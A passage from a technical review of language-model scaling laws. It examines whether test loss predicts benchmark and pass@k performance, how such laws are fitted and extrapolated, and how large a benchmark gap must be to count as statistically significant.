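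For example, let K = 1.5, c = 0.8, E_x = 2.0 and E_y = 2.5. A model with a loss of 3.0 nats on web text then has a loss of 4.0 on the answers. Lowering the web loss to 2.5 lowers the answer loss by 0.64, to 3.36. Lowering the web loss by another 0.5, to its minimum, would lower the answer loss by a further 0.86. Brandfonbrener and colleagues often found c below 1 for benchmarks, which means that the same improvement in test loss lowers the benchmark loss more as models get better.

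*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) tested which training choices change the relation between test loss and loss on the answers. A new optimizer can make models better or worse while keeping them on the same curve, in which case equal test loss still means equal loss on the answers. If it moves them to a different curve, equal test loss no longer guarantees this. The team varied the pretraining data, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), architecture, model size, context length and optimizer settings across more than 6,000 checkpoints.

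They measured the effect of each change as the area between the old and new curves, with losses in bits per byte so that models with different tokenizers could be compared. Changing the data gave an area of 0.22, and no other change gave more than 0.02. The other changes included switching from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba, which compresses the preceding text into a fixed-size state instead of looking back at every token. The researchers concluded that developers should choose their data carefully but can pick an architecture for training efficiency alone.

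### The perplexity-capability correspondence

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) named this idea the perplexity-capability correspondence. It holds that models pretrained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same loss. The paper's method for small experiments relies on this correspondence. Researchers tune small models thoroughly, compare them by loss and scale up the better design.

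If models with the same test loss have the same capabilities, a design that reaches every loss with less compute also reaches every capability with less compute. This holds even if a benchmark score jumps suddenly or gets worse as the loss falls, so a researcher who only wants a better model can ignore benchmarks and doesn't need to predict capabilities. This is the strongest argument for relying on test loss, but it works only if the correspondence between loss and capabilities is exact enough to rank the designs being compared.

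Lourie, Cho and colleagues checked the correspondence between loss and benchmark score on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using models with up to 268 million parameters. They chose training settings at random, with weight decays from 0.0001 to 1, and in some experiments also varied the architecture. The results for each benchmark followed a common trend, though some trends were noisy. But one of the six was MMLU, on which Du and colleagues' models with up to 6 billion parameters were still guessing after 500 billion tokens. Models that are all guessing score about the same whether or not the correspondence holds, so MMLU may have been a weak test of it.

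*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026), a study of what to do when fresh text runs out, provides further support. The models had 14 to 600 million parameters. Some runs repeated the text, and others added machine-written paraphrases of it. Benchmark results from both kinds of run fell on a single curve when plotted against validation loss. Since paraphrases differ slightly from the original text, the relationship between loss and benchmark results may hold despite small changes in the training text.

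### How much of this applies to generated answers?

Apart from Du and colleagues, these teams provide little evidence about generated answers. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Their Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions. Yet the loss of these models followed the power law as well there as on other benchmarks. A good fit therefore doesn't show that a model can pick the right answer, let alone generate one.

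Qin and colleagues included GSM8K and HumanEval, but they measured loss on the reference answers because models this small rarely solve the problems. Reference-answer loss revealed the decline in mathematics in the mixture-of-experts study, but it can't measure how a model continues after its own mistakes.

The training recipes in Mayilvahanan and colleagues' study were also quite similar to one another. They compared weight decays of 0.033 and 0.1, while the values that helped after fine-tuning in Han and colleagues' experiments were 0.3 and above. Both learning-rate schedules in Mayilvahanan and colleagues' study ended with decay, so they didn't test the constant rate that raised the loss but helped fine-tuning. They also didn't train any mixture-of-experts models. They mention one exception from other researchers, who found that starting with a shallow model and adding layers during training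 changed how perplexity translated into accuracy.

Other teams have found exceptions with the data held fixed. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares two transformers trained on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 64 wide layers and the other with 256 narrow ones. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on benchmarks. In *Nexus* (2026), models with up to 3 billion parameters trained with a modified optimizer had nearly the same pretraining loss as models trained with the standard version, but did better on benchmarks.

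### A close trend can hide a gap

The exceptions can be consistent with plots in which all models seem to fall on one curve. Suppose accuracy on a benchmark rises steadily from 20 to 70 per cent as the loss falls from 2.6 to 2.0 nats, and researchers test many models spread evenly over this range. Half use a recipe that always scores 2.5 points above the trend, and half use one that always scores 2.5 points below it, so the recipes differ by 5 points at any given loss. The trend would still explain 97 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and most readers would see a single curve.

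A wide range of losses makes the overall trend look stronger without shrinking the gap between the two recipes. To find that gap, researchers have to compare the recipes at nearly equal loss, with enough runs to distinguish it from noise.

The curves that Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared could still differ by enough to matter. They calculated the area between the curves over a range of 2 bits per byte, so an area of 0.02 means that the curves were 0.01 bits per byte apart on average, or about 0.03 nats per token for tokens with an average length of 4.5 bytes. Teoh measured a loss penalty of the same size for multi-token prediction, and a difference that large would decide most comparisons between training methods.

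Individual pairs of models can differ much more. The team trained a Llama model and a Mamba model, each with about 420 million parameters, on about 8 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Both had a loss of 2.90 nats on held-out text. Their losses on the correct answers to HellaSwag were nearly equal, at 3.02 and 3.01, but on ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions, they were 5.73 for Llama and 5.27 for Mamba.

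Slightly smaller versions of the two models, both with a test loss of 2.98 nats, differed in the same direction, with an ARC-Easy loss of 5.78 for Llama and 5.42 for Mamba. Lowering the test loss by 0.08 nats reduced the ARC-Easy loss by only 0.05 for Llama and 0.15 for Mamba, much less than the difference between the architectures. When the models were trained on C4, another collection of web text, Llama had the lower ARC-Easy loss at both sizes. So the architecture can matter a good deal for a single benchmark, and which one is better can depend on the training data.

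Small differences in loss may also make no visible difference to accuracy. In *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026), two models with 130 million parameters, one trained with AdamW and the other with Muon, differed by 0.017 in validation loss. Their average accuracies on seven tasks were 41.7 and 42.0 per cent, and each model scored higher on some of the tasks. Models this small score close to chance on several of them, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

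### Only 39 per cent of tasks scaled predictably

The best-known criticism of relying on loss is *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed results that Gadre and colleagues published in 2024, covering models of different sizes, several training corpora and 46 tasks. For each task, they checked whether performance changed linearly with the exponential of the loss.

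Test loss closely predicted scores on 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped. The paper gives no numerical cutoff for a close fit, so another team might sort some of the tasks differently. Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that Gadre and colleagues had claimed only that loss predicts the average score over many carefully chosen tasks, which is a narrower claim than the one this result seems to refute.

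The 39 per cent figure is about predicting a score by extending a straight line, not about how often two models with the same loss get different scores. The GSM8K curve that Du and colleagues found was flat and then rose, so it would count as unpredictable by that measure, although all three of their models followed it. Predictions can therefore fail on most tasks even if the perplexity-capability correspondence is true. The tasks on which scores got worse are a more serious problem for anyone who chooses models by loss, because the model with the lower loss would give worse answers.

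Some of the irregularity came from how the researchers ran the tests. To compare ten of the tasks with results from another project, Lourie, Hu and Cho measured the loss of 200 published checkpoints on C4. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores changed direction in one project and improved steadily in the other, but the two projects used different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in the second project because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. They left out another task because the evaluation software listed the wrong answers as correct.

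Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) come closest to a published reply in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted the scores of larger ones on 12 benchmarks, including GSM8K and HumanEval, which score generated answers. The average error was about 2 percentage points. They limit their claim to a fixed data mixture and recipe, and to models trained with more than a minimum amount of compute, which varies by task.

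This shows that benchmark scores can be predictable, but it doesn't show that test loss is a reliable guide to them. Krajewski and colleagues predicted the scores directly from training compute. When they predicted a loss first and then converted it into accuracy, the errors were about three times as large.

Two later papers propose remedies for this issue. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives models varying amounts of help with each problem, so that accuracy rises smoothly even for models that would otherwise score near zero. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that averaging the loss over tokens hides useful information, so it trains a neural network to predict accuracy from the individual token losses. The network's average error on 66 tasks is 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for a standard fitted curve. The network also receives the model's earlier accuracies, so some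 of the improvement may come from those rather than the token losses.

### Different tokenizers and different texts

Losses per token are not comparable between models with different tokenizers. Suppose two models give a passage of 40 bytes the same probability, with a total penalty of 24 nats. One tokenizer splits the passage into 10 tokens and the other into 8. The losses are then 2.4 and 3.0 nats per token, although the models predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the length in bytes instead, and by ln 2 to convert nats to bits, gives

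bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

which is 0.87 for both models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues use bits per character, which solves the problem in the same way.

Losses on different texts aren't comparable even in bits per byte, because some texts are easier to predict. Researchers who compare training corpora therefore have to test all the models on the same held-out text, and the choice of text can determine which corpus comes out ahead. The table shows the losses of two Mamba models from a study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. The models have the same size and tokenizer and were trained on about the same number of tokens, but one was trained on FineWeb-Edu and the other on a version of the Pile, a more varied collection.

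| Loss in nats on | Trained on FineWeb-Edu | Trained on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.32 |
| Held-out Pile | 4.02 | 2.75 |
| Average of five held-out collections | 3.63 | 3.41 |
| Correct answers to five benchmarks | 3.88 | 4.70 |

Each model does better on text similar to its training data. The model trained on the Pile has a lower average loss across the five collections but does much worse on the benchmark answers. Average loss can therefore lead to choosing the wrong corpus, even when the held-out texts are varied.

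Lourie, Hu and Cho found similar reversals in accuracy when they compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large corpus. They measured accuracy on CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation. The RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models when loss was measured on C4, but at a lower loss when it was measured on computer code. This is probably because RedPajama contains a lot of code and C4 contains very little, so training on RedPajama lowers the loss on code without helping much with conversation.

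### How large does the difference in loss need to be?

Du and colleagues' results support using loss alone, at least before fine-tuning, to compare models that share the same data and recipe and differ only in size and number of training tokens. If the recipe changes too, the gap in loss has to be large enough to outweigh any difference in quality that remains at equal loss. In the example with two recipes, accuracy rises by 83 points per nat, so a 5-point gap in accuracy at equal loss corresponds to 0.06 nats. A model whose loss is lower by more than 0.06 nats will give better answers whichever recipe it uses.

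The true gap is usually unknown, and it can be larger after fine-tuning, when Yano and colleagues' model without learning-rate decay made up a deficit of 0.127 nats. But the corrected Chinchilla formula gives a difference of 0.56 nats between a model with 1 billion parameters and Chinchilla, and no recipe change described so far comes close to outweighing that.

Test loss can rule out a poor split of a compute budget between parameters and training tokens, but it is less reliable for choosing between similar splits. The formula predicts that, compared with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, a model ten times as large trained on a tenth of the text would have a loss 0.27 nats higher, which is enough to reject it. A model twice as large trained on half the text would have a loss only 0.026 nats higher. Choosing between this model and the 1-billion-parameter one by loss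 alone would require assuming that models of different sizes follow the same curve to within a few hundredths of a nat, and nobody has tested this so precisely for generated answers.

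## Can scaling laws be fitted to sampled results?

Researchers have fitted scaling laws to sampled results in programming and mathematics. When models are trained the same way, their pass rates follow curves smooth enough to predict a larger model's pass rate from those of smaller models. The predictions work best when the small models already solve some of the problems. But each law describes one training recipe, so it can't show how changing the recipe affects sampled results at equal test loss.

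### GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval

The best-known early forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4 had finished training, the company predicted its pass rate on HumanEval problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The formula was

mean of −ln(pass rate) = A/C^a

where C is training compute, A and a are positive constants, and the mean is taken over problems.

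The logarithm helps because pass rates don't rise in a straight line. Suppose −ln(pass rate) is 3.0 for a small model, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 0.7. The pass rate then goes from 5 per cent to 12, 23, 36, 49, 60 and 70 per cent, speeding up at first and then slowing down. A simple power law therefore produces the S-shaped curve that pass rates tend to follow. The logarithm also makes differences between weak models easier to see. Pass rates of 0.1 and 1 per cent look almost the same on an ordinary scale, but their negative logarithms are 6.9 and 4.6.

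The drawback is that one unsolved problem would make the whole average infinite, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. OpenAI therefore kept only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as good. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

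This filtering can distort the fit. If a small model's true success rate on a problem is 1 in 10,000, it has about a 10 per cent chance of solving the problem in 1,000 attempts. If it does, its measured rate is at least 1 in 1,000, or ten times the true rate. If it doesn't, the filter removes the problem. Small models therefore look somewhat better than they are on the hardest problems that remain. OpenAI suggested that the law holds for every HumanEval problem, but the filtered data can't show this. The company also withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, so outsiders can't repeat the fit.

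### Three laws for pass@k

Schaeffer and colleagues ran a much more detailed test on Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on up to 300 billion tokens of the Pile. They chose Pythia because its developers had released many checkpoints with known token counts, and used about eight per model size. For each checkpoint, they sampled at least 16,384 answers to each of 128 GSM8K problems and 128 MATH problems at a temperature of 1, which let them estimate pass@k for k up to 10,000.

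They fitted three laws, each with its own constants for every value of k. One uses only training compute C:

−ln pass@k = E + A/C^a

Another uses the number of parameters N and training tokens D, as in the Chinchilla formula:

−ln pass@k = E + F/N^b + G/D^g

The last uses the probability R that the model gives to the benchmark's written solutions:

−ln pass@k = E + K·(−ln R)^c

Here the logarithm is taken after averaging over problems, whereas the GPT-4 forecast took it before. A single unsolved problem therefore doesn't make the result infinite, so no filter is needed, but the easier problems dominate the result. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another once in 1,000 attempts. The mean of the two negative logarithms is 3.80, while the negative logarithm of the mean pass rate is 1.38. If the pass rate on the harder problem rises to 1 in 100, the first number falls to 2.65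 but the second only to 1.37.

### How the number of attempts changes the law

In the compute law for GSM8K, the constant E falls from about 2 at k = 1 to nearly zero at k = 100. The exponent a rises from 0.121 at k = 1 to 0.375 at k = 10,000. A tenfold increase in compute therefore divides the part of the fitted value above E by 1.32 for single attempts and by 2.37 for 10,000 attempts.

Suppose a small model has a pass@1 of 1 per cent and a pass@10,000 of 50 per cent. For single attempts, −ln 0.01 is 4.61, which is 2.61 above E. Ten times the compute reduces the 2.61 to 1.97, so the total falls to 3.97 and the forecast pass@1 is 1.9 per cent. For 10,000 attempts, E is zero, so the same increase in compute reduces the whole of −ln 0.50, from 0.69 to 0.29, and the forecast pass@10,000 is 75 per cent.

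| Training compute | Predicted pass@1 | Predicted pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1.0% | 50% |
| 10 times as much | 1.9% | 75% |
| 100 times as much | 3.0% | 88% |

E, called the irreducible error, reflects what the formula predicts for more of the same Pythia training rather than a limit of GSM8K itself. An E of 2 would limit predicted pass@1 to e^−2, or 14 per cent, however much compute a developer used. GPT-4 scored 92 per cent on GSM8K, although its training data included part of the benchmark's training set.

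Even for Pythia, the data don't determine E well. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the compute law follows from the law for parameters and tokens if developers always split their compute optimally between the two, and that both laws should then have the same E. In the fits, E for GSM8K starts at about 2 in the compute law and 3.87 in the law for parameters and tokens. The higher value would limit pass@1 to 2.1 per cent, which rules out the last forecast in the table. Many of the checkpoints were not trained with the optimal split, which may explain some of the disagreement.

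The same proof shows how much compute a poor split wastes. Suppose b and g are both 0.5, and a developer trains a model four times the ideal size on a quarter of the ideal number of tokens. The part of −ln pass@k above E is then 25 per cent larger than with the ideal split. A model with the ideal split could reach the same pass rate with 41 per cent of the compute.

The fitted law is different for MATH, which is harder than GSM8K. At 10,000 attempts, E is still about 0.45, which corresponds to a pass-rate limit of 64 per cent, and the compute exponent reaches about 0.58.

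### How far ahead the laws can predict

To test the forecasts, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted each law to checkpoints trained with less compute and predicted the pass rate of the one trained with the most, the 12-billion-parameter model after 300 billion tokens. On GSM8K, the compute law was reliable for 1 and 100 attempts only if the fit included checkpoints with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the fit had to include checkpoints with at least about a thirtieth.

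With enough checkpoints, the error at k = 1 and k = 100 levelled off at about 10 per cent of −ln pass@k. If the true pass@1 is 2 per cent, an error of this size means a forecast between 1.4 and 3.0 per cent. The relative error was larger at k = 10,000, but relative error can exaggerate small differences when the pass rate is high. If the true pass rate is 98 per cent, a forecast of 96 per cent doubles −ln pass@k, which is a 100 per cent error.

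The law based on parameters and tokens fitted the lower-compute checkpoints more closely than the compute law did, but it was not much better at predicting the target. All three laws predicted the target about equally well, though the compute law was slightly worse for few attempts and the law based on written solutions was slightly worse for many.

Sampling on this scale takes a lot of compute, though apparently less than the published estimate. The paper puts the cost of the GSM8K answers at more than $112,000, based on 320,000 answers per problem, but the accompanying text gives 32,000. With the lower figure, the cost would be about $11,000.

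### Predicting pass rates from written solutions

The law based on written solutions had the most stable constants. On GSM8K, they hardly changed even when Schaeffer and colleagues fitted them only to models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. On MATH, however, the exponent was stable over only about two orders of magnitude, compared with three for the compute law, so the advantage may be specific to GSM8K.

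Even with stable constants, this law can't forecast a future model's performance by itself, because it requires the probability that the model gives to the solutions. Researchers have to train the model first or predict that probability with another law. The method is more useful for a model that already exists, because scoring 128 written solutions can replace sampling the two million or more answers per checkpoint that the team collected for each benchmark.

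R is closely related to reference-answer loss but may not be the same. The paper's formula averages the probabilities of the solutions and then takes the logarithm, although its text describes an average log-likelihood. If two solutions have log-probabilities of −20 and −60, averaging the probabilities first gives a negative logarithm of 20.7, while averaging the logarithms gives 40. Averaging the probabilities almost ignores the less likely solution, which will often be the longer one. Anyone using this law should check which average the fit used.

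The law's success is surprising because a problem can have a vast number of valid solutions and the benchmark supplies only one. Schaeffer and colleagues have no explanation for this, and they ask whether the relation would still hold if developers optimised heavily for it. Some of the close fit is expected because both quantities improve during training.

### One family, one recipe

All the Pythia models in the study share one training recipe. The compute law predicts a single pass rate for a given amount of compute and number of attempts. If two recipes used the same compute and reached the same test loss but had different pass rates, the law could match at most one of them. The results show how pass rates change with scale, but not how they change with weight decay or the learning-rate schedule when test loss is equal.

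Fitting a scaling law to each recipe's sampled results separately could help researchers compare recipes. Suppose two recipes use the same compute and reach a pass@10,000 of 60 and 70 per cent, so that −ln pass@k is 0.51 and 0.36. If both values follow a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.375 and no irreducible error, the weaker recipe would need 2.6 times as much compute to catch up, which is a more useful comparison than "ten points better". If the exponents differed, the advantage would grow or shrink with scale.

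Researchers could also test the law based on written solutions by training models with several recipes and checking whether they all fall on the same curve. If they did, reference-answer loss could replace most of the sampling. Otherwise, studies that compare recipes would still need to sample answers.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses models with many different recipes to estimate what score a developer with a given pretraining budget can expect to reach after further training. The estimate is useful for planning because it allows for differences between recipes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any one training choice.

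### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

Krajewski and colleagues trained their own models instead of using an existing family, with 130 experiments in total. Their training data was 75 per cent web text, 15 per cent code and 10 per cent mathematical reasoning. With 20 training tokens per parameter, they found that

−ln Q = A/C^a

described accuracy Q on all twelve benchmarks reasonably well. This is almost the GPT-4 formula, except that the averaging over problems comes before the logarithm. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. On a test where guessing gives 25 per cent, for example, a score of 40 per cent becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20 per cent.

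They fitted the law to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 operations and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute, a much shorter extrapolation than OpenAI's factor of 1,000. The average error was 1.7 percentage points on HumanEval and 5.6 on GSM8K. On LBPP, another set of programming problems, it was 1.5 points, but scores were so low that this was 13 per cent of the score.

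Unlike the Pythia fits, this formula has no irreducible error, so its predicted accuracy approaches 100 per cent with unlimited compute. When Krajewski and colleagues fitted an upper limit as well, it was still 100 per cent for GSM8K and HumanEval, but an implausible 51 per cent for WebQS, a set of factual questions. Fitted limits are unreliable when all the models are far from a perfect score.

The contrast with Pythia on GSM8K is probably due largely to training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 web text instead, the same formula fitted eight general benchmarks well, but scores on mathematics and code stayed at the level of guessing. A law fitted to one data mixture can therefore be useless for another.

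A second formula covers models with different ratios of tokens to parameters. For GSM8K, the fitted version is

−ln Q = 51,693,336/N^0.8205 + 9,641,845/D^0.6506

For 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, the two terms are 0.209 and 0.298. They sum to 0.506, which corresponds to an accuracy of 60 per cent. Halving the parameters and doubling the tokens gives 57 per cent, while doubling the parameters and halving the tokens gives 56 per cent. Researchers can therefore use the formula to choose how to split the compute budget for GSM8K without using test loss. But these differences are smaller than the simpler law's average error of 5.6 points on the same benchmark, so the chosen split is only approximate.

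For repeated sampling on programming problems, they proposed

−ln pass@k = A · C^−a · k^−(b + d·ln C)

At a fixed amount of training compute, −ln pass@k falls as a power of the number of attempts, k. For example, if pass@1 is 20 per cent and the exponent is 0.3, ten attempts raise the pass rate to 45 per cent. The exponent grows with training compute, so extra attempts reduce −ln pass@k by a larger factor for models trained with more compute. When fitted to smaller HumanEval runs with up to 32 attempts, the law predicted results outside that range with an average error of 2.8 percentage points.

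### Direct prediction or prediction through loss?

The usual alternative is the two-stage method, which predicts a loss from compute and then converts it into accuracy. Krajewski and colleagues got larger errors this way, averaging 4.4 to 4.7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for direct prediction. They attribute the difference to errors compounding across the two stages.

A small error in the first stage can become a large one in the second if the conversion curve is steep. Suppose accuracy is 1/(1 + e^(10(L − 1))), where L is the loss on the correct answers. A model with a loss of 1.00 nats has an accuracy of 50 per cent. If the first stage predicts 1.05 nats, an error of 5 per cent, the second stage predicts an accuracy of 38 per cent, which is 12 percentage points too low.

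*Hinted Scaling Laws* shows the same problem in an experiment designed to help the two-stage method. The curve converting loss to accuracy fitted well with data from stronger models that others had already trained, but the accuracy forecasts were still poor because the predicted losses were slightly wrong.

The evidence that direct prediction is better may not extend to generated answers. Krajewski and colleagues say their comparison averages over all benchmarks, and they give the direct law's relative error as 2.0 per cent. Elsewhere they report an error of 4.7 per cent for the same law on all twelve benchmarks. The average for the six multiple-choice tests is 1.9 per cent, so the comparison probably covered mainly tests of that kind.

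Direct prediction is limited to models that score above chance, and the team left out any that were less than five points above it. The two-stage method can use smaller models because loss keeps falling while accuracy is still at zero. A study whose models solve almost nothing has to predict through loss, draw many more samples, or choose easier problems.

Krajewski and colleagues found that they could convert almost any measure of loss into accuracy for their own models. Loss on general web text worked about as well as the probability of the correct answers. But these models shared one recipe, so nearly all the measures improved together. The same conversion may not work for a model with a different optimizer or a mixture-of-experts architecture, neither of which they tested.

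### Choosing a training budget for many samples

If users will sample many answers from a model, a smaller model has an advantage that the Chinchilla law does not include, because each answer takes less computation to generate. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this when choosing model size. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, where N is the number of parameters. With a sampling budget of S operations for each token position in the answer, a model can make S/(2N) attempts. If the budget is 2 billion operations, a model with 37 million parameters can make 27 attempts, but a model with 901 million parameters can make only one.

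Average accuracy alone does not determine pass@k, because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model solves 10 per cent of problems on its first attempt. Its pass@10 is 65 per cent if every problem has a 10 per cent success rate, but 10 per cent if it always solves one problem in ten and never solves the others. Roberts and colleagues describe the spread of success rates with a beta distribution whose shape depends on the predicted loss. For example, one beta distribution with an average of 10 per cent gives a pass@10 of 26 per cent. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) instead uses a statistical model from educational testing that separates the difficulty of each question from the ability of the language model.

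Roberts and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which extends the Chinchilla formula with a term for the number of attempts. They fitted both methods to 85 existing checkpoints, then trained 21 small models on far more text than usual to test the predictions. The simpler method had an average relative error of 2.8 per cent, compared with 8.4 per cent for the beta method. The recommended models are much smaller and trained for much longer under both methods than under the Chinchilla law.

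The table compares the best of the small models with the best of the conventionally trained ones on four of the eight tasks. All the models had the same training compute and sampling budget.

| Task | pass@k, small model trained for longer | pass@k, conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 49.9% (37 million parameters) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple reasoning (synthetic) | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
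| SciQ (science questions) | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.22% (611 million) |
| ARC-Easy | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |

Choosing between these models by test loss would probably give the opposite result. For the two LAMBADA models, the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss almost 0.4 nats higher for the smaller one, though the formula was fitted to different data and mostly to larger models. The smaller model does better because it makes 27 attempts, while the larger one makes about two. It would lose this advantage if the user could not tell which of its answers was right.

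Roberts and colleagues calculated these pass rates from the probability of the exact reference answer, not from sampled answers, so a correct answer in different words counts as a failure. This is reasonable for LAMBADA, where the answer is one word, but it helps explain the tiny scores on ARC-Easy.

The small models kept their advantage after fine-tuning on three of the tasks, although the recommended amount of extra training was somewhat lower. This fits Springer and colleagues' finding that very long pretraining makes models harder to fine-tune. All the models had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and the tasks were easy enough for them to attempt. Tasks with long solutions that a program checks would be a harder test of the recommendation, since a very small model may never produce a correct solution, however many attempts it makes.

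## How large must a benchmark difference be before it counts?

If two models score around 30 per cent, the gap usually has to be about 7 points on HumanEval, or 2.5 on GSM8K, before chance in which problems were chosen and which answers were sampled becomes an unlikely explanation. A gap that large is enough to say that one trained model is better than another. To say that one training recipe is better, researchers also have to repeat the training with different random seeds, because changing the seed can move a score by several points. Even a gap that passes both tests can come from unequal tuning or from how researchers scored the answers.

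### Too few problems

A benchmark is a sample of the problems its designers could have written, and another sample would give a different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this difference. For a pass rate p on n problems, with one answer to each, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

HumanEval has 164 problems, so a pass rate of 30 per cent has a standard error of 3.6 points, and the model's true pass rate could easily be anywhere from 23 to 37 per cent. If two such models answer different sets of 164 problems, the standard error of the gap between them is √2 times as large, or 5.1 points. The gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, about 10 points, to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Two equally good models would differ by that much only one time in twenty.

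A study that wants to find a real difference needs more problems than this suggests. If the true gap were exactly 10 points, the measured gap would fall short of the threshold half the time. To detect a gap with 80 per cent probability (80 per cent power), the true gap has to be 2.80 standard errors. For a gap of 2 points, this takes

n = 2.80² × 2 × 0.21 / 0.02² ≈ 8,200

problems per model, or 50 times as many as HumanEval has. With GSM8K's 1,319 problems, the smallest gap that a study could reliably detect in this way is about 5 points.

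These formulas assume that the problems are independent. Many benchmarks contain groups of related problems, such as several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates standard errors that account for this grouping. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, the corrected standard error was three times the usual one. GSM-Plus needs the same correction because it contains several versions of each GSM8K problem.

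According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 per cent too small. If a standard error is half what it should be, a gap reported as 2.6 standard errors is really 1.3.

### Comparing models on the same problems

Researchers can detect a gap with fewer problems by giving both models the same problems and comparing the results problem by problem. Problems that both models solve, or both fail, then have no effect on the gap. Two models with pass rates of about 30 per cent would disagree on 42 per cent of problems if their successes were unrelated. Real models tend to fail the same problems, so they disagree less often. Suppose they disagree on only 20 per cent, with 11 per cent solved only by the first model and 9 per cent only by the second. The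 variance of the difference on each problem is then about 0.20 instead of 0.42, and detecting the 2-point gap takes about 3,900 problems instead of 8,200.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the standard error of the paired gap for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, it was about the same as the standard error of a single model's score. Pairing therefore roughly halves the number of problems needed, and it only requires researchers to keep the result for each problem.

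Miller's paper gives a formula for planning such comparisons, but its worked example contains a mistake. The example assumes two models whose scores on each problem are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5. Pairing then reduces the variance of the difference from 1/6 to 1/12, but the paper gives 1/9. With the correct variance, a study would need about 730 problems to detect a 3-point gap, rather than the paper's 969.

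### Why more answers per problem help only partly

Part of the error comes from the choice of problems, and part from the randomness of the answers. Averaging the results of K sampled answers to each problem divides the variance from the answers by K but leaves the variance from the choice of problems unchanged. In another of Miller's examples, the success rates on different problems are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. The choice of problems contributes a variance of 1/12, and with one answer per problem, the randomness of the answers contributes 1/6. Two answers per problem cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. On 164 problems, the standard error falls from 3.9 points with one answer per problem to 2.3 with unlimited answers.

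Extra answers help more in a paired comparison, because pairing has already removed much of the error caused by the choice of problems. Wang gives these approximate HumanEval figures for models that solve about half the problems.

| Comparison | Gap needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Different problems, one answer each | 11 points |
| Different problems, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
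| Same problems, one answer each | 8 points |
| Same problems, averaged over many answers | 2 to 4 points |

The remaining error depends on how similar the models are. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, Wang found that the choice of programming problems contributed about a sixth as much to the standard error as the randomness of the answers did. Scaling studies often compare similar models, so averaging over many answers should usually be worthwhile.

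Lowering the temperature also makes answers less random, but it doesn't necessarily make the score more precise. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and its success rates at a temperature of 1 are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. At a temperature of zero, it always gets a question right if its success rate was above one half, and wrong otherwise. The total variance is 1/4 in both cases, but at zero all of it comes from the choice of questions, so averaging over more answers per question can't reduce it. Wang found a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a test of predicting what short programs do. The choice of problems mattered more at a temperature of 0.2 and the randomness of the answers mattered more at 0.8, but the total error was similar.

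### One trained model or the whole recipe?

In a hypothetical study of two recipes on GSM8K's 1,319 problems, the first model solves 24.0 per cent and the second 28.5 per cent. Even without pairing, the standard error of the gap is 1.7 points, so the 4.5-point gap is 2.6 standard errors and clearly significant. The second model is very probably better at problems of this kind.

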